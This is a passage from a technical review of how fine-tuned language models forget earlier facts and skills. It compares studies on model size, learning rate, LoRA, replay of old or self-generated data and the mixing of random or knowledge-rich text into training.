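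The effect of size is less certain than the formula suggests. Bethune and colleagues fine-tuned each model at a thirtieth of its highest pretraining learning rate, which was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones. The larger models' lower learning rate could account for some of the thirteenfold difference between the two middle terms. The formula's average error for arXiv papers is 0.48% of the total loss. On a loss of 3, that would be 0.014, more than half of the largest model's middle term.

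### How much room a model has left

A larger model usually also has a lower pretraining loss. To separate the effect of size from that of loss, *Forgetting in Language Models* compares models of different sizes that reached the same pretraining loss. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Some runs penalized changes to the model's predictions on English text. In other runs, they pretrained models on general web pages and fine-tuned them on mathematical text.

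At equal pretraining loss, larger models forgot less, with or without the penalty. The penalty reduced forgetting much more than extra size did. With a weak penalty, every model reached the Spanish target but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, models forgot little, but small models and those that had trained for very long could not reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

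The researchers attribute this to capacity. Earlier estimates put the amount a language model can store at 2 to 4 bits per weight. After training on 20 tokens per weight, a model with 6 million weights could learn Spanish with almost no decline in its English. After 17,000 tokens per weight, it was close to full, and each improvement in Spanish made its English worse. The researchers used model size and pretraining loss as proxies for spare capacity and did not measure stored information directly.

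After learning more strings, Llama kept only 0.5% of the 2,000 random values that Chen and colleagues had first taught it. Lack of room can't explain a loss that large. Each value, such as 8219acf2, carries 32 bits, so the whole set carries 64,000 bits. At 2 bits per weight, Llama's 8 billion weights can store 16 billion bits. Even if the model had been completely full, storing a second set of values would have displaced only about one part in 250,000 of its contents, or at most twice that if the keys are counted too. The loss must therefore come from how training changes the weights.

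The experiment with invented places supports this, since a million identifiers did far less damage than a million name-like places.

### Larger models that forgot more

In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found that larger models forgot more. They used LoRA to fine-tune four sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on five tasks, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, with only 1,000 training examples per task. They measured forgetting as the drop in the average score on six general benchmarks. The last column shows the results when they added a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the new task's inputs.

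| Weights | Score before | Score after | Points lost | Points lost with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 2.0 |

After training, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest model had before training. Larger models lost more partly because they started with higher scores, but they also lost a larger share of their original scores, with the loss rising from 19% to 31% as model size increased.

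The last column makes lack of capacity an unlikely cause of the forgetting. With the penalty, the models still made most of their gains on the new tasks (1.8 points on average instead of 2.5), and the forgetting nearly vanished at every size. If Qwen's developers trained all four sizes on similar amounts of text, as is common, the smallest model would also have had the least spare capacity.

The learning rate may account for the disagreement. Riemer and colleagues used 0.0001 for every model size, a value they had chosen in preliminary runs with the 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models usually need lower rates, so this rate may have been too high for the 14-billion-parameter model. Bethune and colleagues lowered the rate for their larger models.

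The studies also differ in when they stopped training and how they measured forgetting. Marek and colleagues trained every model to the same loss on the new data. Riemer and colleagues gave every model the same training, and the largest learned slightly more than the smallest. Their benchmarks include tests of following exact instructions and writing working code. A model that has just learned to write headlines may fail those tests because it answers in the wrong style, even if its loss on ordinary text has hardly changed. Larger models could be more prone to this kind of lost access without being more prone to erosion. To find out, researchers would have to tune the learning rate at each size, stop at equal performance on the new task, and record both benchmark scores and loss on ordinary text.

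Limited evidence suggests that larger models forget fewer facts. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models have a higher forgetting baseline, the level at which retention stops falling. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, the two larger models stayed more accurate on held-out pretraining facts than the smallest one. Neither study shows whether larger models better retain facts from an earlier fine-tuning stage.

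### The learning rate and the amount of training

A higher learning rate moves the weights further at each step, so it should cause more forgetting after the same number of steps, even if its only effect is to speed up training. Testing whether the learning rate itself affects forgetting requires comparing models that have learned the new data equally well.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion weights on MedCalc, a set of about 10,000 medical calculation problems, and also tested them on general mathematics, coding and instruction following. At a learning rate of 0.000001, the models averaged 53.4% on MedCalc and 69.2% on the general tests. Using five times that rate raised the MedCalc average by 2.4 points, to 55.8%, but lowered the general average by 31 points, to 38.1%.

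These runs don't isolate the effect of the learning rate, because Lin and colleagues tested the checkpoint with the best MedCalc score from each run. The models may have trained for different numbers of steps and fitted the data to different degrees. Marek and colleagues controlled for fit by pretraining models with 6 million weights to the same English loss, then fine-tuning them at different rates to the same Spanish loss. Lower rates still caused less forgetting, but with diminishing returns. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps needed without improving the model.

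At such low rates, the result of training depends almost entirely on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. Halving the rate of a later stage without changing its number of steps therefore has about the same effect as stopping it halfway. In Chang and colleagues' OLMo pretraining runs, the fitted trend was that facts lost 25 points of their gain for every tenfold increase in steps. On that trend, stopping halfway would preserve a modest 7.5 points or so, though this is only a rough guide for fine-tuning. The model would also learn less of the later data.

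Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights each on dialogues with a helpful assistant. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, so that the schedule would not affect the comparison, and tracked the average score on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Whenever two runs had the same training loss, the run with the higher learning rate had the lower benchmark score, and its internal activations had rotated further from those of the original model.

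To find out why, Rofin and colleagues examined the first 100 updates in one model. For each update, they moved the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones, measuring the loss and the rotation of the activations along the way. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the distance, but each further increment lowered the loss by less. As an invented example, a step of size $s$ might rotate the activations by $s$ units and lower the loss by $s - s^2/2$. A step of 0.2 would then lower the loss by 0.18, with about 1.1 units of rotation per unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 would lower it by 0.5, with 2 units of rotation per unit. Larger steps therefore rotate the activations more for the same reduction in loss.

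The same effect appeared in a very simple model with 100 features. Pretraining had given the model some features that the new task needed and others that it didn't. There were fewer examples than features, so many different settings fitted the new task perfectly. Training with small steps kept most of the unneeded features, while training with large steps lost much more of them. Facts from an earlier stage are similar to these unneeded features, because the later data neither require them nor rule them out.

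These comparisons match the training loss but not the distance the weights moved. A model trained at a high learning rate may have moved its weights farther to reach the same loss, which would increase forgetting under the second-order formula. This matters little in practice, but it leaves open whether larger steps also increase forgetting in some other way. The pattern was weaker on Tülu 3, another instruction dataset, where most of the forgetting happened early and the benchmark scores then stayed fairly level.

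None of these learning-rate experiments measures recall of fine-tuned facts. The closest evidence is from Palit and colleagues, who found that a higher rate deepened the temporary collapse, but this finding is more about losing access to stored knowledge than about gradually losing the knowledge itself.

### Unlikely tokens and safe learning rates

Lin and colleagues also found one case where a higher learning rate did little harm. They trained models to judge how well a product matches a shopper's search. When the target text contained only the final label, without reasoning, a rate of 0.000005 gave about as good a balance as 0.000001.

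Their explanation is that forgetting comes mostly from tokens that the model considers unlikely, because these produce the largest updates. For a fixed improvement $\Delta$ on the new task, they derive a bound on the rise in loss on old data,

$$\text{rise in old loss} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the effective size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. They also show that, for a given tolerance for forgetting, the largest safe step shrinks with the square root of the number of unlikely tokens per example. Four times as many unlikely tokens would halve it. These results rest on simplifying assumptions, and an upper bound on forgetting does not prove that actual forgetting rises with $\lambda$.

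They used the idea to design a training method that gives less weight to unlikely tokens. Each token's loss is weighted in proportion to $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the token and $\tau$ controls how strongly the method favours likely tokens. At the higher learning rate on MedCalc, the method raised the average general score from 38.1% to 50.2% and lowered the MedCalc score by less than 2 points.

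The method seems a poor fit for a stage that teaches new facts, because the answers consist mainly of tokens to which the model assigns low probability. It could be more useful in a later stage that teaches a skill or a style.

### Why longer pretraining can increase forgetting

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that more pretraining can make a model worse after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, an OLMo-1B model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% lower on several benchmarks than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. They conclude that long pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights, including changes from fine-tuning.

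Lack of room is one possible reason, but Rofin and colleagues propose another. They argue that pretraining leaves the model in a region where the loss curves more steeply, so that a given movement of the weights does more damage. The steepness depends on the learning rate. In a direction with curvature $h$, a step of gradient descent multiplies the distance $w$ from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$:

$$w' = w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w.$$

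If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, each step overshoots and lands further away than it started, so training can't stay there. Neural networks tend to drift towards this limit as they train. Lowering the rate raises the limit and lets the model settle in steeper regions. (Language models usually train with Adam, for which the exact limit is different.)

Measuring curvature directly takes too much computation in a large model, so Rofin and colleagues added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the predictions changed. They applied this to SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose developers had kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it at the end. In both models, sensitivity to noise stayed level during the constant phase and rose sharply when the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after a fixed amount of fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Gradual filling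 of the model's capacity does not explain this timing well, because the model was training on new text throughout the constant phase.

But a more direct test contradicted the explanation. The researchers continued pretraining SmolLM3 from a late checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant learning rate and once with the rate falling to zero over the second half. Sensitivity was similar in both runs and, if anything, declined slightly. They suspect the run was too short or that the change of training data disturbed it, and they do not claim to have shown that lowering the rate causes the sensitivity.

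*Forgetting in Language Models* suggests that both capacity and learning rate affect forgetting. Models of the same size and pretraining loss forgot less if they were pretrained at a higher learning rate, which capacity alone would not explain. Capacity probably matters more in the model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight than in OLMo-1B, which was trained on about 3,000.

The same reasoning might apply to a first stage of fine-tuning. If the learning rate falls to zero at the end of that stage, the model may end up in a steep region of the loss, making the facts easier to disturb later. None of these studies tested this, although a test would need only two runs with different learning-rate schedules in the first stage and the same later stage.

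### LoRA against full fine-tuning

LoRA changes a model by training relatively few numbers. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, found that it protected old knowledge better than full fine-tuning, though the benefit depended on the data. After continued pretraining on code, models scored 0.617 on general ability with LoRA and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on coding instructions, the scores were 0.509 and 0.414. The two methods scored almost the same after training on mathematics, with 0.616 against 0.613 for continued pretraining and 0.567 against 0.559 for instruction training.

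*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares models that fit the new task equally well and finds that LoRA still forgets less than full fine-tuning, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, however, LoRA learned less and forgot more. That result comes from one model of 205 million weights, fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematical text at a single learning rate of 0.00001.

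The experiments by Lin and colleagues contain both patterns. The table gives their scores in per cent for two models at two rates.

| Model and learning rate | MedCalc, full | MedCalc, LoRA | General tests, full | General tests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, 0.000001 | 49.5 | 12.6 | 62.0 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 0.000005 | 54.6 | 17.3 | 33.4 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.000001 | 54.8 | 19.5 | 78.4 | 76.4 |
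| Qwen3-4B, 0.000005 | 57.8 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 75.7 |

At the lower rate, LoRA learned less and kept slightly less general ability, as in Marek and colleagues' run. At the higher rate, it kept far more. LoRA's own general scores hardly changed between the two rates, so what reversed the comparison was the sharp drop under full fine-tuning. (For a third model, Gemma3-4B, the paper gives exactly the same general score for LoRA at both rates, 12.41%, which looks like a failed run or a copying error.)

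Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same learning rate is unfair, because a given rate changes the full weights by a different amount under LoRA, which usually needs a higher rate. LoRA barely learned the task at the rates in the table. If training also stops only when the new task no longer improves, as in Marek and colleagues' run, a model trained with LoRA may train for longer and forget more. They did not test this explanation.

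Raising the learning rate also carries a risk. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning at high rates in a sweep on RoBERTa-base, an older and smaller language model. At those rates, LoRA had given the weight matrices many strong directions unlike any in the pretrained model. Riemer and colleagues also saw severe forgetting with LoRA at a rate of 0.0001, but they did not compare it with full fine-tuning.

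LoRA therefore probably forgets less than full fine-tuning when both use well-chosen learning rates and reach the same performance, but this isn't guaranteed. There is less reason to rely on it for facts, because it did little to protect known facts when Qwen2.5-1.5B learned unknown ones.

### Replay from the model's own samples

Low learning rates slow training, but Marek and colleagues found that replay removes much of the need for them. When they mixed English text into the Spanish training batches, a model trained at a high rate reached the Spanish target much sooner, without most of the forgetting that the high rate otherwise caused.

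Replay usually requires the old data, which developers of open models often do not publish. A language model can generate a substitute, since it has learned to imitate its training text. Marek and colleagues froze a copy of the model before fine-tuning and sampled text from it, prompting it with only a start-of-document marker. They then penalised the model being fine-tuned for changing its predictions on those samples. In the 205-million-weight model, this worked about as well as real pretraining text at preventing forgetting.

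Another option is to train the model to predict each sampled token. On average, this pushes the weights in the same direction as the penalty, but it is noisier because each sample contains only one of the tokens the frozen copy might have produced. The penalty uses the copy's full set of probabilities and worked slightly better.

The choice mattered more for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. The original pretraining data are not public, so they used either the model's own samples or the public data for OLMo 3, another model. The penalty nearly eliminated forgetting with both. But when they trained the model to predict the OLMo text directly, it forgot more than with no replay. They suggest that the model had to learn a second unfamiliar body of text, whereas with the penalty it only had to keep its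 existing predictions.

Riemer and colleagues also tried replaying text that their models had generated, but it was not varied enough to make a meaningful difference. They don't describe how they sampled it. Replaying public web text worked better. One replayed passage per training example reduced the average drop on general benchmarks from 15.4 points to 5.4. Adding a weak penalty for changed predictions reduced it to 2.8, and the models learned the new tasks as well as before.

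Whether self-generated replay protects fine-tuned facts depends on what the model generates. In a small test, Marek and colleagues taught a model of 2 million weights four tasks in turn, such as adding numbers and reversing digits. Its samples looked just like the earlier training examples, and replaying them prevented all forgetting. Llama's samples resembled pretraining text even after instruction tuning. If a model that has learned 2,000 facts also generates mostly general text, few of its samples will mention those facts, and the penalty will protect its general predictions without directly protecting the facts.

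## Experiments that change the training mixture

A developer who wants a model to keep its fine-tuned facts can replay some of them during later training. This requires access to the facts and control over the later training. It protects the replayed facts directly, but it protects the others only from damage that affects all the facts alike. The developer can also replay general text, either the original pretraining data or a public substitute. This doesn't require access to the facts, but it is meant to preserve general skill, so any protection of the facts is a side effect.

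The last option is to mix in text that the model never learned and doesn't need to remember, such as lists of random words. This requires no old data. A developer could also do it in the first stage, before releasing a model that other people will fine-tune.

### Replaying some of the facts

Chen and colleagues added 1%, 5% or 10% of the first-stage facts to Llama's later training. The table shows average retention in per cent. "Facts" means LAMA, EntityQuestions and WebQA, and "other" means the five mathematics, code and chat datasets.

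| First-stage facts | Later data | No replay | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Facts | 17.9 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Random strings | Other | 40.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| PopQA | Facts | 52.9 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| PopQA | Other | 64.9 | 92.7 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| TriviaQA | Facts | 44.3 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 57.8 |
| TriviaQA | Other | 71.4 | 81.8 | 92.6 | 94.4 |

Replay preserves fine-tuned facts very well when the later data are not facts, but when they are, even 10% replay leaves average retention at about 42% to 65%. Chen and colleagues give 60% as the ceiling. That is roughly right for the averages, but retention stays above 78% for all three sets when the later data are WebQA.

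These scores include the replayed facts, which matters when retention is low. After training on LAMA, the model retained 2.2% of the 2,000 strings without replay and 13.2% with 10% replay. If it retained all 200 replayed strings, it retained only about 64 of the other 1,800 (3.6%), so replay may have protected little beyond the replayed strings. Individual scores are noisy, though, since retention after LAMA was 13.7% with 1% replay but only 6.3% with 5%.

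Chen and colleagues expected replay to be weak for facts because facts are mostly unrelated. In the first-order account, a training step on fact $b$ changes the loss on fact $a$ by about $-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$. Replaying one random string can protect another only through what they share, which is little more than the form of the question and the type of answer.

However, this can't explain the difference between the rows of the table, because the strings are equally unrelated to each other whether the later data are mathematics or facts. The difference must come from the damage that the later data do. After training on mathematics, code or chat, most of the damage seems to be common to all the facts. Replaying 20 strings raised average retention by 34 points, or roughly 680 strings, even though those 20 contain no information about the rest.

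Chen and colleagues infer that the model still stored the missing facts but could not retrieve them. That is plausible, but replay ran throughout the later stage, so it may have kept the model from losing the facts rather than restored access to them. A stronger test would be to finish the later stage without replay and then train briefly on a few of the old facts, as Zheng and colleagues did with their invented biographies.

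The pattern also fits the simple model of Palit and colleagues, in which replay protected the other old facts from much of the collapse but little of the erosion. Later training on facts may cause more damage specific to individual facts. Alternatively, a few replayed questions may be enough to keep quiz answers separate from mathematical solutions, but not from the answers to another quiz. The replay results don't distinguish between these explanations.

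### Mixing in text that does not contain the facts

If replay works by changing the course of training rather than by reteaching facts, other text might work too. Chen and colleagues call their method REMIX, for random and generic data mixing. Its main version adds random words to the first stage and knowledge-rich text to the later stage, with two added passages for every original training example.

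Each random passage has 50 words drawn uniformly from a large word list. The prompt contains the passage and an instruction to memorise it, and the target is the same 50 words, so the model can copy the answer from the prompt without storing it. In the later stage, the model has to complete partial passages from Knowledge Pile, a collection of text rich in factual knowledge.

The method's motivation comes from the sign rule for interference. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the old facts after an ordinary first stage, and $g_{\text{new}}$ the gradient on the later data at the same point. Let $g'_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient on the later data and the added text together, at the weights that a mixed first stage would reach. To first order, mixing reduces forgetting if

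$$g_{\text{old}} \cdot g'_{\text{new}} \;>\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}.$$

Mixing data in the first stage can reduce forgetting by moving the model to a point where the two sets of data conflict less. In the later stage, mixing can change the direction of the update so that it does less damage to the model's memory of the old facts.

In the later stage alone, if the added text makes up a share $m$ of each batch, the combined gradient is $(1-m)\,g_{\text{new}} + m\,g_{\text{text}}$. The condition then reduces to $g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{text}} > g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$, so the added text only has to conflict less with the old facts than the later data do.

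Adding other text to the mixture can reduce forgetting per step without reducing it over the whole stage. In the earlier two-weight example, the old gradient is (2, 1), the later gradient is (−1, 0.5), and one step raises the old loss by 0.15. If two thirds of each batch is now text with the gradient (1, −2), which is perpendicular to the old gradient, the combined gradient is (0.33, −1.17) and a step raises the old loss by only 0.05. But getting through the later data now takes three times as many steps, so the total is again 0.15. To reduce the total, the added text must lower the loss on the old facts or lead the weights along a path that raises that loss less.

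Chen and colleagues argue that the best text to mix in during the first stage is unrelated to both the facts and the later data. Their derivation treats each stage as a single step and assumes that the product of two curvature matrices is positive in every direction, which is not true in general. The derivation is better read as the idea behind the experiment than as an explanation of the results.

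### Where mixing helps and where it hurts

The table gives Llama's average retention for each combination Chen and colleagues tried. Here the fact data also include new examples from the dataset the model learned first.

| Added to first stage / later stage | Strings, after facts | Strings, after other | PopQA, after facts | PopQA, after other | TriviaQA, after facts | TriviaQA, after other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
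| Nothing / nothing | 13.5 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 58.4 | 39.8 | 57.9 |
| Random words / nothing | 28.8 | 77.9 | 53.7 | 72.2 | 51.0 | 68.3 |
| Knowledge text / nothing | 8.4 | 52.2 | 17.5 | 82.2 | 8.8 | 77.8 |
| Nothing / random words | 2.1 | 28.8 | 31.2 | 65.6 | 22.3 | 60.6 |
| Nothing / knowledge text | 27.8 | 29.8 | 86.4 | 72.2 | 90.6 | 56.3 |
| Random words / knowledge text | 53.2 | 60.8 | 84.9 | 73.8 | 88.9 | 62.0 |

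The main version of mixing raises retention after training on fact data from 13.5% to 53.2% for the strings and from 39.8% to 88.9% for TriviaQA. For the two quiz sets, all of the gain comes from the knowledge text in the later stage, which works slightly better without the random words. Only the strings need both the knowledge text and the random words. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on two later stages in a row, retention of the strings was still at least 30 percentage points higher with mixing than without it.

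Adding the wrong text at the wrong stage greatly reduces retention. Adding knowledge text to the first stage cuts retention of TriviaQA from 39.8% to 8.8% after later training on fact data. When the later data are not facts, however, this is the best choice for both quiz sets. Adding random words to the later stage lowers retention of all three sets after training on fact data. The runs that reduce retention add as many passages as the successful runs, so training on more text does not by itself protect the facts.

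A developer who changes only the first stage therefore has to guess what the later data will be. Random words are the safer choice because they raised all six averages.

Even with mixing, the model forgets most of the earlier data after training on some later datasets. After GSM8K, it retains 12.5% of TriviaQA with mixing in both stages and 9.4% without it. Replaying 10% of the facts gives 93.0% retention after GSM8K, although the replay experiments also had a much higher baseline (57.6%). When the model learns more random strings, it retains only 10.6% of the old ones despite mixing. Mistral, which forgot little of the quiz sets without mixing, gains much less from it. Mixing raises Mistral's retention of the strings after fact data from 15.0% to 43.5%, but lowers its retention of TriviaQA from 83.2% to 80.5%.

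Chen and colleagues also added knowledge text while fine-tuning Llama directly on the later datasets, and tested facts it knew from pretraining. With fact data, the added text raised average accuracy on known PopQA facts from 30% to 52%. With the other data, it lowered that accuracy from 24% to 11%, and accuracy on known TriviaQA facts from 37% to 18%. These drops are surprising because general text seems most useful for protecting pretraining knowledge. As with the earlier tests of pretraining facts, exact-match scoring may explain some of the drops.

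The paper's introduction understates mixing's advantage over replay in retaining random strings. It compares 53.2% for mixing with 41.6% for replay, but the mixing average includes the runs with more random strings, for which there are no replay results. On the three datasets that both experiments used, mixing keeps 67.4% of the strings. It also does better on PopQA (85.7% against 64.8%) and TriviaQA (88.4% against 57.8%). After training on the other data, however, replay does better on all three sets, even against the best mixing combination for each.

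It is still unclear why mixing in ordinary text helps a model retain random strings. In further tests on the strings, Chen and colleagues found that scientific papers and ordinary web pages worked about as well as Knowledge Pile, so the text doesn't need to be especially rich in facts. In Palit and colleagues' account, narrow later data pushes all the old facts towards the same few answers. A broad mixture might prevent this, but nobody has measured that shift in these runs.

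### Penalties, LoRA and the layers that hold the facts

Several older methods try to limit forgetting without adding data. Chen and colleagues tested a penalty on changes to important weights, a penalty on changes to the model's predictions, and LoRA. The table gives average retention after training on LAMA, EntityQuestions and WebQA.

| Method | Strings | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 46.0 | 37.8 |
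| Weight penalty | 27.3 | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| Behaviour penalty | 17.5 | 40.7 | 38.9 |
| LoRA | 57.8 | 82.4 | 83.4 |
| Mixing in both stages | 67.4 | 85.7 | 88.4 |

Both penalties do badly, but this was not a strong test. The weight penalty is meant to protect weights that matter for the old facts, but Chen and colleagues estimated importance from the current training batch, which in the later stage would contain new data. The WebQA result is also suspicious. With this penalty, the model reportedly keeps 76.7% of the strings after WebQA, exactly the same figure as for PopQA, but only 0.1% after LAMA and 4.3% after EntityQuestions.

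The behaviour penalty compares the model with an "original reference model", but the paper doesn't specify whether this reference had already learned the facts. If it had not, the penalty would do nothing to preserve them. The choice of reference could matter a great deal, since in the experiments with known and unknown facts, self-distillation worked well when the reference was a copy of the model that had just trained on known facts.

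LoRA prevents forgetting nearly as well as mixing does, although it did little to protect known facts in those same experiments. But LoRA often learns less of the new data, and Chen and colleagues don't report how much it learned here, so the comparison is incomplete.

Chen and colleagues also used the logit lens to look at where in the network the facts appear. This technique applies the model's output layer to its internal state after each earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. For 100 examples from each set, they recorded the first layer at which the right word piece was among the top ten predictions. Mixing made this layer slightly earlier on average, moving it from 26.8 to 25.9 for the strings, from 23.5 to 22.1 for PopQA, and from 24.2 to 22.6 for TriviaQA. They conclude that mixing makes the model store facts in earlier and more varied layers,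 where the facts are less likely to be forgotten.

The evidence for this is weak. The spread across layers grew clearly only for the strings, and it shrank slightly for PopQA. The standard deviations reported for the strings, 15.9 and 21.6, are too large for layer numbers that average about 26 in a 32-layer model, so they must measure something else. The logit lens shows where an answer becomes readable, which may not be where the model stores it. The models in which the answer appears at an earlier layer are also the ones that still remember it, so the earlier appearance could be a result of retention rather than its cause.

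In a more practical test, Chen and colleagues checked whether the model could use the strings by naming two keys and asking for the value of the first. When later training used fact data, mixing in both stages again helped, raising accuracy from 0.7% to 11.2%. When it used other data, mixing random words into the first stage alone raised accuracy from 8.6% to 29.1%. The model still failed most of these questions, although it had once learned the strings perfectly.

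### Approximate replay with a penalty on drift

To protect general ability, Riemer and colleagues replayed passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. They call this approximate replay and combine it with a penalty on drift from the original model:

$$\text{loss} = \text{loss on the new task} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is a model's predicted probabilities, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the new predictions differ from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

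Replaying more passages per training example helps little. The average loss on general benchmarks was 5.4 points with one passage, 4.6 with three and 4.9 with seven.

These methods don't target facts from an earlier fine-tuning stage. Web pages don't contain invented facts, and the penalty applies to the model's predictions on the new task's inputs, not on questions about the old facts. For the penalty to protect such facts at all, the original model in the formula would have to be the one that had just learned them. This is easy with LoRA if the facts are already in the main weights, because switching off the later LoRA addition gives exactly that model without a second copy in memory.

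### Why a replay percentage needs its unit

In *Forget About It*, Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025) studied the forgetting of a skill rather than facts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and then on three legal tasks, including spotting unfair clauses in terms of service. During the legal training, they replayed mathematics from a fixed store of 500 examples, which supplied 1%, 5% or 10% of all input tokens. They averaged the results over three runs.

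| Share of input tokens | Share of supervised tokens | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | – | 70.9 | 90.2 |
| 1% | about 11% | 74.5 | 89.7 |
| 5% | about 38% | 74.9 | 89.0 |
| 10% | about 56% | 75.8 | 88.8 |

The model scored 74.8% on GSM8K before the legal training, so 1% replay preserved nearly all of its score. However, replay made up a far larger share of the supervised tokens, shown in the second column, than of the input. Supervised tokens are those used to compute the loss, which here are the answers and not the prompts. The legal examples have short answers, so most of their tokens only provide context.

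If a replayed token is $k$ times as likely to be supervised as a new one, replay with input share $p$ has a supervised share of

$$s = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

Setting $k$ to about 12 gives 11%, 39% and 57%, which is close to all three rows. At the 10% setting, more than half of the supervised tokens were mathematics. Even the share of supervised tokens does not directly measure influence, because some tokens produce much larger gradients than others.

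Replayed facts can also make up a much smaller share of the supervised tokens than of the training examples. Suppose someone replays 200 of 2,000 original facts, with 5-token answers, among 2,000 mathematics problems with 150-token solutions. The replayed facts are 10% of the original facts and 9% of the training examples, but only 0.3% of the supervised tokens.

Studies of replay measure its amount in different units. Chen and colleagues use the share of old facts, Riemer and colleagues the number of passages per new example, and Kleiman and colleagues the share of input tokens. The 1% in Bethune and colleagues' scaling law is a share of plain text, where normally every token is supervised. Measured as a share of supervised tokens, the smallest amount of replay in the legal experiment was about 11%, so that experiment does not confirm that 1% is enough.

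Another reason not to apply these figures to facts is that replaying 500 mathematics examples can keep a general method in use, but 500 quiz questions don't contain the answers to other questions. Qwen3-1.7B also scored 79.9% on GSM8K before any of this training, so the first stage hadn't improved its mathematics. Replay may have preserved a skill from pretraining as much as anything learned in the first stage.

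### What the changes cost in learning the new data

Reducing forgetting is of little use if the model also learns less of the new data. In the mathematics-then-law experiment, 1% replay raised the mathematics score by 3.6 points and lowered the law score by 0.4. Increasing replay from 1% to 10% raised the mathematics score by another 1.3 points and lowered the law score by another 1.0. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came with little loss in law, but the rest came with a nearly equal loss.

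Kleiman and colleagues also tested a method that needs no old examples. Four times during the legal training, they moved the weights part of the way back to their values from before it began. A weaker version of this method scored 72.3% in mathematics and 90.4% in law, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who cares more about law. A stronger version scored 73.0% and 88.1%, both lower than the scores with 1% replay.

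The trade-off from penalizing drift depends on the penalty's strength. The table shows Riemer and colleagues' results for strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, averaged across four model sizes. It lists the points lost on general benchmarks and the points gained on the new tasks.

| Penalty | Lost, no replay | Gained, no replay | Lost, one passage per example | Gained, one passage per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
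| None | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| Weak | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Medium | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Replay alone barely reduced new learning, and a weak penalty slightly improved it. A strong penalty prevented forgetting but also prevented most of the new learning. The scores measure how closely the model's text resembles a reference answer, so they may not predict how well a model learns new facts under a penalty.

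In principle, a model trained with a penalty can still learn new facts, though the penalty may slow the learning. For example, if the original model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.0001, the total loss under the strong penalty is still lowest when the trained model gives that answer a probability of about 0.89. This is consistent with the self-distillation experiments, in which the model learned almost all of the unknown facts.

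Replaying general text can even improve performance on the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, pretrained models with 150 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of instructions, mathematics or code. They mixed web text into the fine-tuning data and shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps the same. Ordinary fine-tuning would have needed 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much mathematics data or 1.09 times as much code to reach the same loss on held-out text.

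Replay also helped Llama models with 8 billion weights, improving web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by up to 2%. In the small models, replay helped most when pretraining had contained little of the target data. It no longer helped in a variant that moved three quarters of the code data into pretraining.

Kotha and Liang suggest that replay makes the first steps of fine-tuning more stable and reduces overfitting to a small dataset. Less overfitting is useful for mathematics or Basque, where the model has to handle new examples, but it doesn't obviously help with isolated facts, which the model has to memorise exactly. Their experiments don't measure whether replay helps or hinders this memorisation.

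All these methods also require extra computation. If a fraction $\rho$ of the steps goes to replay, covering the same new data takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many steps, so using half of the steps for replay doubles the total. Riemer and colleagues replay one passage per example, which also roughly doubles the amount of training. Chen and colleagues add two passages per example, which triples the number of examples in each mixed stage.

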